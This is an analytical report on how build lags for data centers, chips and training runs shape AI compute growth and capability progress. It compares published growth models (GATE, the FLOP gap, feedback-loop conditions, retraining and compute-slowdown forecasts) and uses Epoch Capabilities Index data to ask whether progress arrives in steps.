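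The shortage lasted beyond the spring. Anthropic was still struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft in October, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026). In November, the analyst Nick Patience reported a survey in which 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini.

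A takeoff, in which AI progress speeds up sharply, would run into the same limit. A takeoff shorter than the build lag would have to run on compute that companies had already built or ordered, though that could still be a lot. If companies had ordered enough to triple their compute every year, it would triple during a one-year takeoff, but it couldn't grow tenfold however much they were willing to pay. Better algorithms could get more out of the same hardware without waiting for new data centers.

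Burtsev illustrates how much spare compute a fast takeoff might need. The step from human-level AI to much more capable AI is assumed to require 100 times as much compute, while the supply grows by about 28% a year. If the step takes nearly 12 years, the supply grows about 19-fold in that time, and a starting supply of eight times the initial need is enough. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, the step takes less than half a year. The supply would then grow by only 12%, so companies would have to start with about 89 times the initial need. Even if the supply tripled every year, they would have to start with about 61 times the initial need. Burtsev did not estimate the hundredfold increase, and a smaller one would require less spare compute.

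### Can growth still become infinite?

In some growth models without delays, growth speeds up as output rises, and output becomes infinite on a definite date. *Explosive growth from AI automation* studies one such model, in which output funds both research and more machines, including machines that do human work. It finds that this happens when r + d is greater than 1, where *r* measures the returns to research and *d* the returns to inputs that investment can increase. If *r* is 0.32, as one estimate suggests, *d* has to be greater than 0.68.

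AI probably doesn't meet such a condition today. In a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI's feedback loops aren't yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

A fixed delay prevents compute from becoming infinite in finite time, even if the loops are strong enough to cause this without the delay. Suppose that doubling compute quadruples the rate at which it pays for new compute. With no delay and suitable units, compute K grows according to K′(t) = K(t)². If it starts at 1 unit, it reaches 10 units after 0.9 years and becomes infinite after one year.

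With a one-year delay, the equation becomes K′(t) = K(t − 1)². Suppose the company had 1 unit of compute throughout the year before the start. In the first year, its compute grows at a rate of 1² = 1 unit a year, reaching 2 units. Growth in the second year depends on compute in the first, which rose from 1 to 2 units, so the growth rate rises from 1² = 1 to 2² = 4 units a year. This adds 2.3 units over the second year. Later years can be calculated the same way.

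| Year | Arrival rate, start to end of year | Compute at the end | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 2.0 | 2.0x |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 4.3 | 2.2x |
| 3 | 4 to 19 | 13.3 | 3.1x |
| 4 | 19 to 177 | 78 | 5.9x |

The compute that arrives each year depends only on the finite amount the company had the year before, so the total always stays finite. Growth still gets faster every year. The company reaches 78 units after four years. Without the delay, it would have reached that total about five days before the end of the first year.

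Compute could again become infinite in a finite time if the delay shrank fast enough. Suppose each pass triples compute and takes half as long as the last, so that the passes take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on. An unlimited number of passes would fit into two years, and compute would be infinite by the end of the second year. If the passes instead took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total length would grow without limit, so compute would never become infinite. Any minimum delay, even a single day, would also prevent this. Making chips and putting up buildings always takes some time, so actual compute can't become infinite this way.

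To prevent infinite growth, a delay must have a true minimum, not just a positive average. Appleby and Patterson (2017), in *Blow-up and superexponential growth in superlinear Volterra equations*, study growth that depends on its whole past, with past values weighted by age. If part of the response is immediate, growth that would become infinite without a delay can still become infinite. When feedback rises as a power of size greater than one, it does so however small the immediate part is. The gradually adjusting investment in *Explosive growth from AI automation* has such an immediate part, so combining it with strong enough feedback would allow infinite growth, while a fixed lag would not.

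The delay also has to affect whatever drives the growth. *Punctuated evolution due to delayed carrying capacity* (2009) models a population whose environment can support more members if the population was larger in the past. The delay affects only this capacity, and in some cases the population still becomes infinite in finite time. Similarly, a long wait for data centers doesn't hold up better algorithms that run on existing machines, although developing and testing each new algorithm causes a separate delay.

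### Overshoot and investment cycles

Delays can also lead companies to build too much. Suppose customers need 100 units of compute, the industry runs 60, and new compute takes two years to arrive. The industry orders the missing 40. A year later it still runs only 60, so if it ignores its earlier order, it orders another 40. The first 40 units arrive in year two and meet demand, and the next 40 arrive in year three, when nobody needs them.

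A company wouldn't forget its own orders, but it can't see all of its competitors' orders. If several companies each order enough to serve the same customers, together they can order too much. The faster demand grows, the sooner it absorbs the surplus. If demand were 100 units and companies had 40 extra, absorbing them would take less than four months if demand tripled each year, but 22 months if it grew 20% a year. An overshoot is therefore most harmful when growth slows, which is also when it is most likely.

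*A Macrodynamic Theory of Business Cycles* (Kalecki, 1935) bases a theory of recessions on this kind of delay, and *Annual Survey* (Tinbergen, 1935) explains how it works. Orders rise with profits and fall as companies accumulate more equipment, and deliveries follow orders after a fixed time. In a boom, companies keep ordering because the equipment hasn't arrived yet, and making it keeps factories busy. Once it arrives, each machine earns less and companies cut their orders, but equipment ordered during the boom continues to arrive. Later, old equipment wears out faster than companies replace it, profits per machine recover, and orders rise again.

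With values that Kalecki considered realistic, the cycle lasts about ten years. The model oscillates only if it includes both the delay and the effect of existing equipment on orders. Tinbergen thought the effect of equipment was questionable. Kalecki had chosen a case in which the cycles continue indefinitely, but Tinbergen noted that small changes in the data determine how quickly they die out.

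The length of the delay can determine whether a cycle occurs. *Exogenous Versus Endogenous for Chaotic Business Cycles* (2015) gives an example from a later version of Kalecki's model. After a small disturbance, the economy returns to its steady state if the delay is shorter than 5.4 time units, but settles into a lasting cycle if it is longer. This threshold depends on the other numbers in the example, so it can't be converted into a number of years for AI.

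Kydland and Prescott (1982) took a less dramatic view of delays in *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations*. They assumed that equipment takes several quarters to build, and described their model's fit to postwar US data as surprisingly good. In this kind of model, changes in technology set off the fluctuations, and people respond sensibly rather than repeatedly reordering by mistake. However, a 1985 working paper with the same main title estimated a very similar model, got conflicting results and couldn't explain much of the variation in investment.

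Construction time itself seems to have had a modest effect on business cycles. Christiano and Todd note in *Time to Plan and Aggregate Fluctuations* (1996) that Kydland and Prescott got similar cycles whether building took one quarter or four. Christiano and Todd find that planning matters more, because it costs little but prevents companies from changing their investment quickly. The projects in one older survey took 22 months on average, including 7 months of planning.

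Kalecki's fixed wait between order and delivery fits AI investment fairly well, and high recent revenue encourages companies to order more. Two of his other assumptions fit poorly. He kept replacement constant, but AI companies must soon replace their chips, so a surplus of chips would lose its value faster than a surplus of factories. He also assumed that deliveries always match orders, but some AI contracts can be cancelled. Anthropic has $213.8 billion of arrangements that are conditional or that one side can end, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). One supplier, Lambda, missed a lease deadline, and Patience reports that Anthropic may now cancel a $34.9 billion contract with it.

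The outside shocks in Kydland and Prescott's model resemble the surprise Anthropic had in early 2026. They found small effects, but this is less reassuring for AI because a gigawatt campus can take three years or more to build, rather than the four quarters in their model. Their model also relies on people moving work and leisure between periods, which matters for a whole economy but has little bearing on one industry.

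Build times may change in a slump, which neither model allows for. Fernandes and Rigato (2025), in *K Wasn't Built in a Day*, found that Indian companies finished existing projects faster and started fewer new ones when credit became scarce. If AI companies did the same at the end of a boom, they would open the data centers already under construction sooner, just as demand fell short of expectations, and start fewer new ones.

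The buildings might still be useful later. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) compares AI data centers to the fiber-optic cables that telephone companies laid too early, which were eventually used but had often been financed in the wrong way. A data center owner with long-term debt faces a similar risk if newer chips make the old ones uncompetitive before the loans are due.

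## How do published models of AI growth treat these delays?

Several well-known models of AI growth leave out the delay in getting new compute or represent it as a cost. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) makes fast expansion expensive but assumes new compute can be used immediately. Cunningham and colleagues analyze whether growth would accelerate on its own, and their answer doesn't depend on how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes. Narrower studies measure the effect of retraining AI models or of a slower supply of compute.

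### In GATE, money buys compute immediately

GATE models the whole world economy. Each year, an imaginary planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital such as factories, computing hardware, and research into better chips and software. More compute lets AI take over more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to invest. The planner knows in advance how automation will unfold and divides output to give people the most valuable consumption over many decades. The planner doesn't have to persuade investors or wait for customers to pay, so GATE resembles the earlier case in which investors trust a forecast.

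An equation for adjustment costs represents the difficulty of expanding quickly. With simplified symbols, it is

B = Q/(χaH) × ((1 + aqH/Q)^χ − 1)

Here Q is the existing compute, H is the computing power a dollar buys at ordinary prices, and q is the yearly value of new hardware at those prices. B is what the planner actually pays for that hardware. The constant *a* sets how soon the extra cost becomes serious, and χ (chi) sets how steeply it rises. *GATE* considers values of χ above 2, so costs rise more than quadratically with the rate of investment.

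The table shows the average price of new hardware when *a* is one year and χ is 3, values chosen for illustration.

| Compute added in a year, as a share of existing compute | Average price, relative to the ordinary price |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 100% | 2.3 times |
| 200% | 4.3 times |
| 900% | 37 times |

At these values, the planner could multiply the world's compute by ten within a year by paying 37 times the ordinary price. The new hardware counts as soon as the planner buys it, because compute grows according to

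Q′(t) = q(t) × H(t) − δ × Q(t)

where δ is the share of hardware that wears out or becomes obsolete each year, about 30%. Every term has the same date, *t*. A build lag of τ years would replace q(t) with q(t − τ), and then no price could bring the compute forward. GATE does run in one-year steps, but these are there to make the calculation manageable, and sufficiently short steps of other lengths give similar answers.

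Some of the evidence *GATE* cites for these steep costs shows a delay rather than a cost. In one study, chip factories took 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production.

A constant build lag doesn't slow growth that investors foresee and pay for in advance, but GATE's cost applies to fast growth every year, however early the planner foresees it. GATE's cost can therefore slow steady growth in compute more than a build lag would, but it slows a sudden jump less.

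GATE also leaves out the training lag. Its planner adds compute to the largest training run continuously, and AI can do more tasks as soon as the run's total compute rises. *GATE* gives two reasons for this. When training budgets grow exponentially, most of the total compute is recent, so it matters little whether it was added continuously or in separate runs. Developers also train in many phases and can release early versions while training continues. These are good reasons to ignore the gaps between runs, but not to ignore the months a company may spend testing a model or the time customers need to adopt it.

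### The $25 trillion result

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the planner in the GATE model would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output and 50 times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate project. The planner invests so much because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that value. Such a large investment is worthwhile only if it makes full automation arrive sooner.

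A build lag would have kept most of the $25 trillion from producing running compute in 2025, at any price. If only a tenth of it went on chips, at the $30,000 price in *GATE* for one of Nvidia's H100s, the planner would need about 83 million of them. That is more than 40 times as many as TSMC made in 2024, and the planner might have to wait years for new factories.

A planner who faced this wait might still start spending early, since the factories and power plants have to come first, but the benefits would arrive later and be worth less. GATE's default settings discount future consumption by 5% a year, and by more if people will be richer, because an extra dollar then matters less to them. With these settings, a benefit that arrives three years late loses about a quarter of its value if consumption grows 3% a year, and about two-thirds if consumption grows 23% a year, the rate of economic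 growth that GATE gives for 2027. This rough calculation suggests that the $25 trillion figure depends heavily on compute arriving immediately, though it doesn't produce a new optimal figure.

Potlogea and Ho consider GATE's figure of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and they aren't sure why actual investment is so much lower than the model's optimum. They don't list construction time among the possible explanations, which include benefits that AI companies can't capture, fear of regulation or taxes, and uncertainty about the cost of automating physical work.

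Potlogea and Ho tested two of their explanations by making the planner undervalue research by a factor of ten and setting a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks. With both changes, the best investment fell to around 15% of world output, still more than $15 trillion. They treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they would weigh this against the harm AI might do.

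Epoch AI is more cautious in the model's documentation, where it describes GATE's results as conditional on many assumptions and separate from its own forecasts. It recommends the model for studying broad patterns and warns that the numbers are much less reliable. The software sometimes fails to find the best path, so Epoch AI advises users to check surprising results by changing the settings slightly.

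A reviewer who assessed *GATE* for Epoch AI called it impressive and recommended publication, but found its assumptions about adjustment costs controversial and wanted more explanation of the formulas, especially the one for adding ordinary capital. *GATE* acknowledges that electricity supply and chip manufacturing could limit compute in ways its cost equation doesn't fully capture.

### From an amount of compute to a date

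GATE's link between compute and automation draws on an earlier model, Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Davidson introduced the "FLOP gap", which measures how much more effective compute AI needs to go from significantly affecting the economy to doing every task. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing. In GATE, each tenfold increase in effective compute within this gap automates the same additional share of tasks.

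The gap is measured in effective compute, so the time needed to cross it depends on how fast effective compute grows. Suppose the gap is a factor of 10,000 and algorithms improve 3x a year. If hardware also grows 3x a year, effective compute grows 9x a year and crosses the gap in 4.2 years. If companies can instead buy hardware only with revenue and must wait a year for it to arrive, hardware grows 1.83x a year by the earlier calculation, and the crossing takes 5.4 years.

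Without better algorithms, the same one-year delay would lengthen the crossing from 8.4 years to 15.2. Such a delay therefore matters less when much of the progress comes from software, as long as a lack of hardware doesn't slow software research.

### Whether growth accelerates, and how soon

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up without a push from outside, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. When revenue buys compute and data, this happens if three feedback effects add up to more than one:

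ab/(1 − s) + v(c + d) + bv(e + k)/(1 − s) > 1

Each letter is an elasticity. The table shows what each one measures and gives invented values.

| Symbol | A 1% increase in | Raises | By |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | AI capability | The pace of algorithmic improvement | 0.5% |
| b | Algorithmic efficiency | AI capability | 0.3% |
| s | Algorithmic efficiency | The pace of further algorithmic improvement | 0.5% |
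| v | AI capability | Revenue | 2% |
| c | Training compute | AI capability | 0.3% |
| d | Data | AI capability | 0% |
| e + k | Compute for experiments and for running AI researchers | The pace of algorithmic improvement | 0.25% |

The term ab/(1 − s) represents the research loop, in which more capable AI finds better algorithms, which in turn make AI more capable. With the invented values, this term equals 0.3. The term v(c + d), for revenue spent on training compute and data, equals 0.6, and the remaining term, for revenue spent on research compute, equals 0.3. Together they add up to 1.2, so growth would accelerate, though no single loop would be strong enough to cause this alone.

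The formula assumes that revenue earned today adds compute today, and that 1% more revenue means new compute arrives 1% faster. A delay would slow this feedback loop but not weaken it, and the total would stay the same, as in the simpler calculation earlier.

In the earlier example, doubling the company's compute quadrupled the rate at which it paid for more. Growth still sped up with a one-year delay, but the company took about four years instead of one to reach the same size.

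Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the formula could use a company's whole budget instead of its revenue, because much of the budget comes from investors who expect future revenue. A better AI model might then raise the budget sooner than it raises sales, and by more. The formula would account for the larger increase but not for how much sooner it comes.

When they turn to data, they measure only the research loop. They leave out the economic loops partly for simplicity and partly because those loops will be slower. They estimate that the threshold is a rise in research productivity of about 15% for each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI models.

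Actual gains seem to be smaller. Claude models gained 16 points between early 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster, and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers have reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

On these figures, the research loop has at most about 0.6 of the strength it needs to sustain acceleration alone. The economic loops could push the total above one if they added another 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues plan to estimate the economic loops in future work. If those slower loops do push the total above one, the build lag would greatly affect how soon the acceleration became noticeable.

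### Retraining slows a loop that needs no new chips

If AI improved only its own software, it could avoid the delay of building data centers but might still have to wait for new models to train. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, studies a period in which AI does all AI research and each improvement helps it find the next. Forethought calls the paper a rough research note.

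Without accounting for retraining, Forethought estimates that AI software must double in efficiency about five times before its pace of improvement doubles. The number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

With retraining, developers first improve the software and then train a new model with it. To double the overall pace, they have to halve the time each step takes. Five software doublings make the research twice as fast but don't shorten training. Developers can halve the training time by using a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the computing power, instead of training a more capable model as they normally would. The pace therefore doubles after six software doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer.

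The extra doubling matters more when progress would otherwise be very fast. If one doubling were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two. The argument assumes that developers can spread training across chips well enough for half the computing to take half the time. If they can't, retraining could slow progress much more. On the other hand, the argument treats research and training as consecutive steps, although researchers can keep improving the software while a model trains.

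Forethought also made two simple spreadsheet models, which give much longer delays. Both start just after developers have trained the first AI that can do all AI research, when software is already improving about ten times as fast as it did in 2025. One applies each improvement immediately, and the other divides the compute equally between research and continual retraining.

The table shows how many months pass before software efficiency becomes infinite. In reality, progress would reach some other limit first.

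| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, 30-day initial run | Retraining, 100-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

If the pace doubles after every three software doublings, a 100-day initial training run lengthens the time from about 5 months to 16, and a 30-day run lengthens it to 10. Retraining achieves little at first because it adds to a total that already includes the initial run. In the 100-day case, total effective training has grown by only 60% after 60 days. Giving half the compute to retraining may also cause some of the slowdown, since it leaves less for research.

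The two methods differ in what they assume happens before AI takes over the research. In the calculation that gives six doublings, developers shorten their training runs as research speeds up. If research and training had both sped up tenfold, a 100-day run would already have shrunk to about 10 days. The spreadsheet combines much faster research with runs that still take 100 days, as might happen if automation came suddenly.

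So far the evidence fits the spreadsheet better, because the largest training runs with published lengths have stayed at about three months. But developers would have more reason to shorten their runs if research sped up sharply, so past run lengths are only weak evidence of how long runs would take then.

Developers could avoid some of the wait by improving a model they have already trained, as they often do now. Forethought mentions better prompts, better use of tools, more efficient ways to run a model, and perhaps fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). The retraining calculations leave these improvements out, so they may overstate the delay.

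Forethought concludes that a software explosion is unlikely to finish in less than 10 months unless training runs have already become much shorter or other improvements are large. Its calculations include training time but not safety testing, which could add to the wait even if a company used each model only internally.

### Forecasting from a slower supply of compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) takes a slowdown in compute as given and estimates how much later AI would reach certain abilities. It measures those abilities by METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

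They assume that an AI model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. They also assume that algorithmic progress depends on the compute companies use for experiments, not on how many researchers they have. Compute and time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates between 2019 and 2025. Together, these assumptions give

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

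If the growth rate of compute halved, a time horizon that had doubled every 7 months would double every 14.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this rule to OpenAI's forecast of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. In the resulting projection, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than on the earlier trend. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown.

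The delays also grow if each increase in compute brings a smaller gain than the last. In that version of the forecast, AI that completes week-long tasks with a 50% success rate arrives seven years late instead of two.

The build lag affects these dates only through the compute forecast a user enters. The rule has no training lag, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge, but this omission makes little difference. If compute growth halved in 2028 and the training lag were six months, models released during the next six months would still benefit from the earlier growth, so later milestones would arrive about six months sooner than the rule predicts. That difference is small compared with delays of four to seven years.

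The weakest step is the assumption that algorithmic progress depends only on compute for experiments. This rules out the software loop that Forethought studies, in which automated researchers speed up progress on the same chips. Whitfill and colleagues also tested a case where human researchers matter too. With staff numbers growing at their usual rate, halving compute growth still reduced horizon growth by about 45%. That calculation doesn't allow for a sudden surge in automated researchers.

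Whitfill and colleagues tested another part of the argument, the link between training compute and time horizon, using two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of different sizes built with the same algorithms. The 30 data points lay close to straight lines on logarithmic scales, with some leveling off among the largest models. The researchers don't consider this evidence decisive.

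Progress has also been faster than the trend the projections started from. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, although METR later lowered some recent measurements by up to 20%. If compute growth didn't speed up by a similar proportion, something else must have contributed, and time horizons might then slow down less than compute. The projected dates are probably also too late, because AI was already ahead of the trend by the time the slowdown was due to begin.

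The table compares the five models and shows how a longer delay would affect each result.

| Model | What it calculates | Where time enters | Effect of a longer delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | The investment that makes lifetime consumption most valuable | Fast expansion costs more | A build lag would rule out a sudden jump in compute at any price |
| Davidson's FLOP gap | The extra effective compute needed for full automation | The growth rate of effective compute | Slower compute growth means more years to cross the gap |
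| Cunningham and colleagues | Whether feedback is strong enough for acceleration | Nowhere in the condition | Acceleration comes later, but the condition stays the same |
| Forethought | How quickly AI software improves itself | The length of training runs | One case takes 16 months with a 100-day run, or 10 with a 30-day run |
| Whitfill and colleagues | The length of tasks AI can complete | The forecast of compute growth | Slower compute growth postpones difficult tasks the most |

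## Do the delays make progress arrive in steps?

Most AI companies improve their best model in steps, but the industry's best model has improved fairly smoothly since the start of 2025. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Anthropic, Google and xAI each gained more than seven points with a single release during 2025, while the best score across the industry never rose by more than about three points at once. The industry's best score made its two largest jumps since GPT-4 in late 2024, after OpenAI developed a new way to train models.

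### Why steps seem likely

AI companies get much of their computing power in large lumps. Chip makers release a new generation of chips every year or two, data center campuses open one or more buildings at a time, and a company usually waits for a cluster to be ready before it starts a large training run. Customers see no improvement until the company releases the model. If each new model needs a much larger cluster than the last, it can't arrive until contractors have built that cluster.

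OpenAI's early models arrived in steps. Each whole-numbered generation up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Training compute for the largest models has grown about 5x a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes nearly three years, which is about the time between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

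GPT-4 was also a large step in ability. Epoch AI gives it 126 points on the index, compared with 113 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from OpenAI's previous generation. Scores from that period are uncertain by several points, but the 13-point gap is larger than any later jump in the industry's best score.

### One large build or four small ones

Suppose company A opens one campus every two years, and each opening multiplies its compute by nine. Company B opens a new phase every six months. To match A's growth over two years, B's four phases must each multiply its compute by the fourth root of nine, or about 1.73.

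| Month | Company A's compute | Company B's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.73 |
| 12 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 18 | 1 | 5.20 |
| 24 | 9 | 9.00 |

Both companies' compute grows by an average of 3x a year, and both will have 81 units after four years. But A's compute stays flat for two years and then jumps ninefold, while B's increases at least every six months. On the day before A opens a new campus, B has more than five times as much compute.

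Over the two years, B's machines can also do 2.7 times as much work as A's. B can use them to serve customers or run experiments while A waits, but B pays for them earlier.

These jumps can be roughly converted into points on the Capabilities Index, where the best score has recently risen about 14 points a year. If compute growing 3x a year caused all of that rise, A would jump 28 points every two years and B would jump seven every six months. If compute caused only half and better algorithms supplied the rest gradually, A would jump 14 points and B 3.5.

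### What smooths the jumps

Few companies build the way A does. The campus at Abilene opened one building at a time over more than a year. Anthropic rents from several suppliers, whose sites open on different dates, and in 2026 it added Colossus 1, which was already built.

A company can also combine clusters when none is large enough alone. OpenAI wanted another tenfold increase in compute for GPT-4.5 and couldn't get it in one cluster, so it trained the model across several. *GPT 4.5* quotes a discussion in which Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, describes this. OpenAI had to change its training software to use multiple clusters.

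Between large pre-training runs, companies release improved versions of existing models. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new version scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Version numbers are weak evidence of how a company trained a model, but this one suggests an update within one generation.

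Customers who could switch suppliers didn't have to wait those 75 days for a better model. Google released Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon in the meantime, and Anthropic followed with Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 overtook Carbon on a separate index run by the research company Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Carbon stayed slightly ahead on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks.

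Several companies with staggered schedules can produce smooth growth even if each one builds like company A. Suppose four of them open campuses six months apart, and each new campus gives its owner 1.73 times as much compute as the company that opened the previous one. Each company's compute still jumps ninefold every two years, but the largest amount at any one company grows 1.73x every six months, as B's does.

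This works only while the schedules stay staggered. A new generation of chips reaches many buyers at about the same time, and a memory shortage can delay them all. New training methods can also spread between companies within months. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic had released their own by the end of February 2025.

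### How often the lead changes, and by how much

GPT-4 had the highest score on the Capabilities Index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI finds that no later model has led for as long, and that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the leader changed 17 times from February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

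Epoch AI's later data, which run to September 1, 2026, show the lead changing somewhat less often. Claude Fable 5 took the lead on June 9 and still had it 12 weeks later. OpenAI made 12 of the 17 models that took the lead, and eight of those 12 replaced another OpenAI model, so the lead passed between companies only nine times.

Frequent changes of leader don't prove that progress is smooth, because a company can take the lead with a tiny improvement. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by only 0.3 points, so GPT-4's year at the top ended because a rival caught up, not because of another leap. Four of the 17 changes raised the best score by less than a point, well within the margin of error. In another edition of Epoch AI's data, Fable 5 scores 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3, so Fable 5 never takes the lead.

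The size of the gains is better evidence. From January 2025 to June 2026, 11 models raised the best score by an average of 1.8 points each. The largest gain, from GPT-5.5 Pro, was 3.2 points. Company A's jumps would have been at least four times as large, even if compute caused only half of the progress.

Epoch AI fits a straight line to the scores of reasoning models that set a record on release, and finds that they have risen 14 points a year since September 2024. All 13 models lie within about 2.2 points of the line, or eight weeks of progress. The best score stays flat until a better model comes out, so it falls below the line between releases. The largest shortfall since the start of 2025 was 3.7 points, just before Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025. That is about three months of progress, far less than a two-year wait between campuses would cause.

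In a different analysis, Epoch AI puts the change in pace earlier, in April 2024. It finds that the best score rose about 8 points a year before then and about 15 points a year afterward. The estimates go back to December 2021, but Epoch AI warns that the scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. Both analyses show a lasting increase in the rate of progress rather than a single jump followed by a return to the old rate.

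Comparing only the famous releases makes the steps look much larger. Epoch AI found large gains on the leading tests of the time from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. GPT-5 scores nearly 24 points above GPT-4 on the Capabilities Index, but nine other models had taken the lead in between, and GPT-5 was only 2.5 points better than the best model available the day before its release.

### Single companies move less smoothly

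The table uses the same data to show how much the developers differ. For each one, it lists the largest increase in the developer's own best score from a single release between January 2025 and August 2026, and the longest wait for a new best score that ended in that period.

| Developer | Largest gain from one release (points) | Model | Longest wait (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4.8 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 17 |
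| Anthropic | 7.5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18 |
| xAI | 8.3 | Grok 3 | 32 |
| Google | 8.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 |
| Meta | 19.5 | Muse Spark | 52 |
| Best of all developers | 3.2 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 15 |

A rival's release can split one company's jump into two smaller steps for the industry. GPT-5.2 Pro raised OpenAI's best score by 4.8 points in December 2025. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro 23 days earlier, which had already raised the industry's best score by 2.8 points, so GPT-5.2 Pro raised it by only another 2.0.

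Even without rivals, OpenAI's progress would have been fairly smooth, because it releases models often. Its largest gain was only about one and a half times the industry's largest. Competition does more to smooth progress when companies release their best models less often. Someone who used only Meta's models would have waited a year after Llama 4 for a gain that other companies had spread over many releases.

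These company figures overstate how much the delays cause steps. Meta was far behind when it released Muse Spark, and a company catching up can adopt methods others have already developed. The waits are also approximate, because Epoch AI hasn't scored every model and sometimes uses the date of a later version. For example, it lists Grok 3 under April 2025, although xAI first released it in February.

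### New hardware and new methods

The largest jumps in the industry's best score since GPT-4 came from the first reasoning models. The best score was 130.0 until September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, which scores 135.8, and the smaller o1-mini, which scores 136.6. Three months later, the full o1 raised the best score by another six points.

Developers train reasoning models with much more reinforcement learning than they used for earlier models. Before reasoning models, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI. With the new methods, tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and it cost far less because the starting amount was smaller.

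In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer using the old methods could spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, it could get about the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. A company could therefore make a large advance without waiting for a larger cluster. Epoch AI based its estimate of the saving on limited data, and the saving varies from one test to another.

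GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 offer a closer comparison, because OpenAI released them less than six months apart. GPT-4.5 relied on a very large pre-training run and scores 137.6, five points below o1, which was already on sale. GPT-5 scores 150.0, although Epoch AI estimates that it took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 did.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have time to run the experiments and produce the training data this would have required, since rivals were already taking its customers. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than one of Anthropic's smaller models.

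If GPT-5 had continued the old pattern of a hundredfold increase in compute with each generation, its pre-training would have taken about 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5's training is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about a fifteenth as much.

Other models also show a weak link between the size of a training run and the best score. Epoch AI estimates, again speculatively, that xAI used more than seven times as much compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, but Grok 4, released a month earlier, scores about three points lower. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest training runs grew far more.

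New hardware still contributed to progress, because companies also use it for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute, which includes experiments and final training runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Researchers can start more experiments as each building opens, and the results can improve several later models. A large addition of hardware can therefore produce a series of small improvements instead of one big one.

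### From a new cluster to a new model

The clearest documented link between a cluster and a model is between Colossus 1 and Grok 3, which came out about five months after the cluster was running. Grok 3 scores 8.3 points above Grok-2, so the new cluster coincided with a large step for xAI. But Grok 3 scores 3.6 points below o1, which had come out in December, so it didn't raise the industry's best score.

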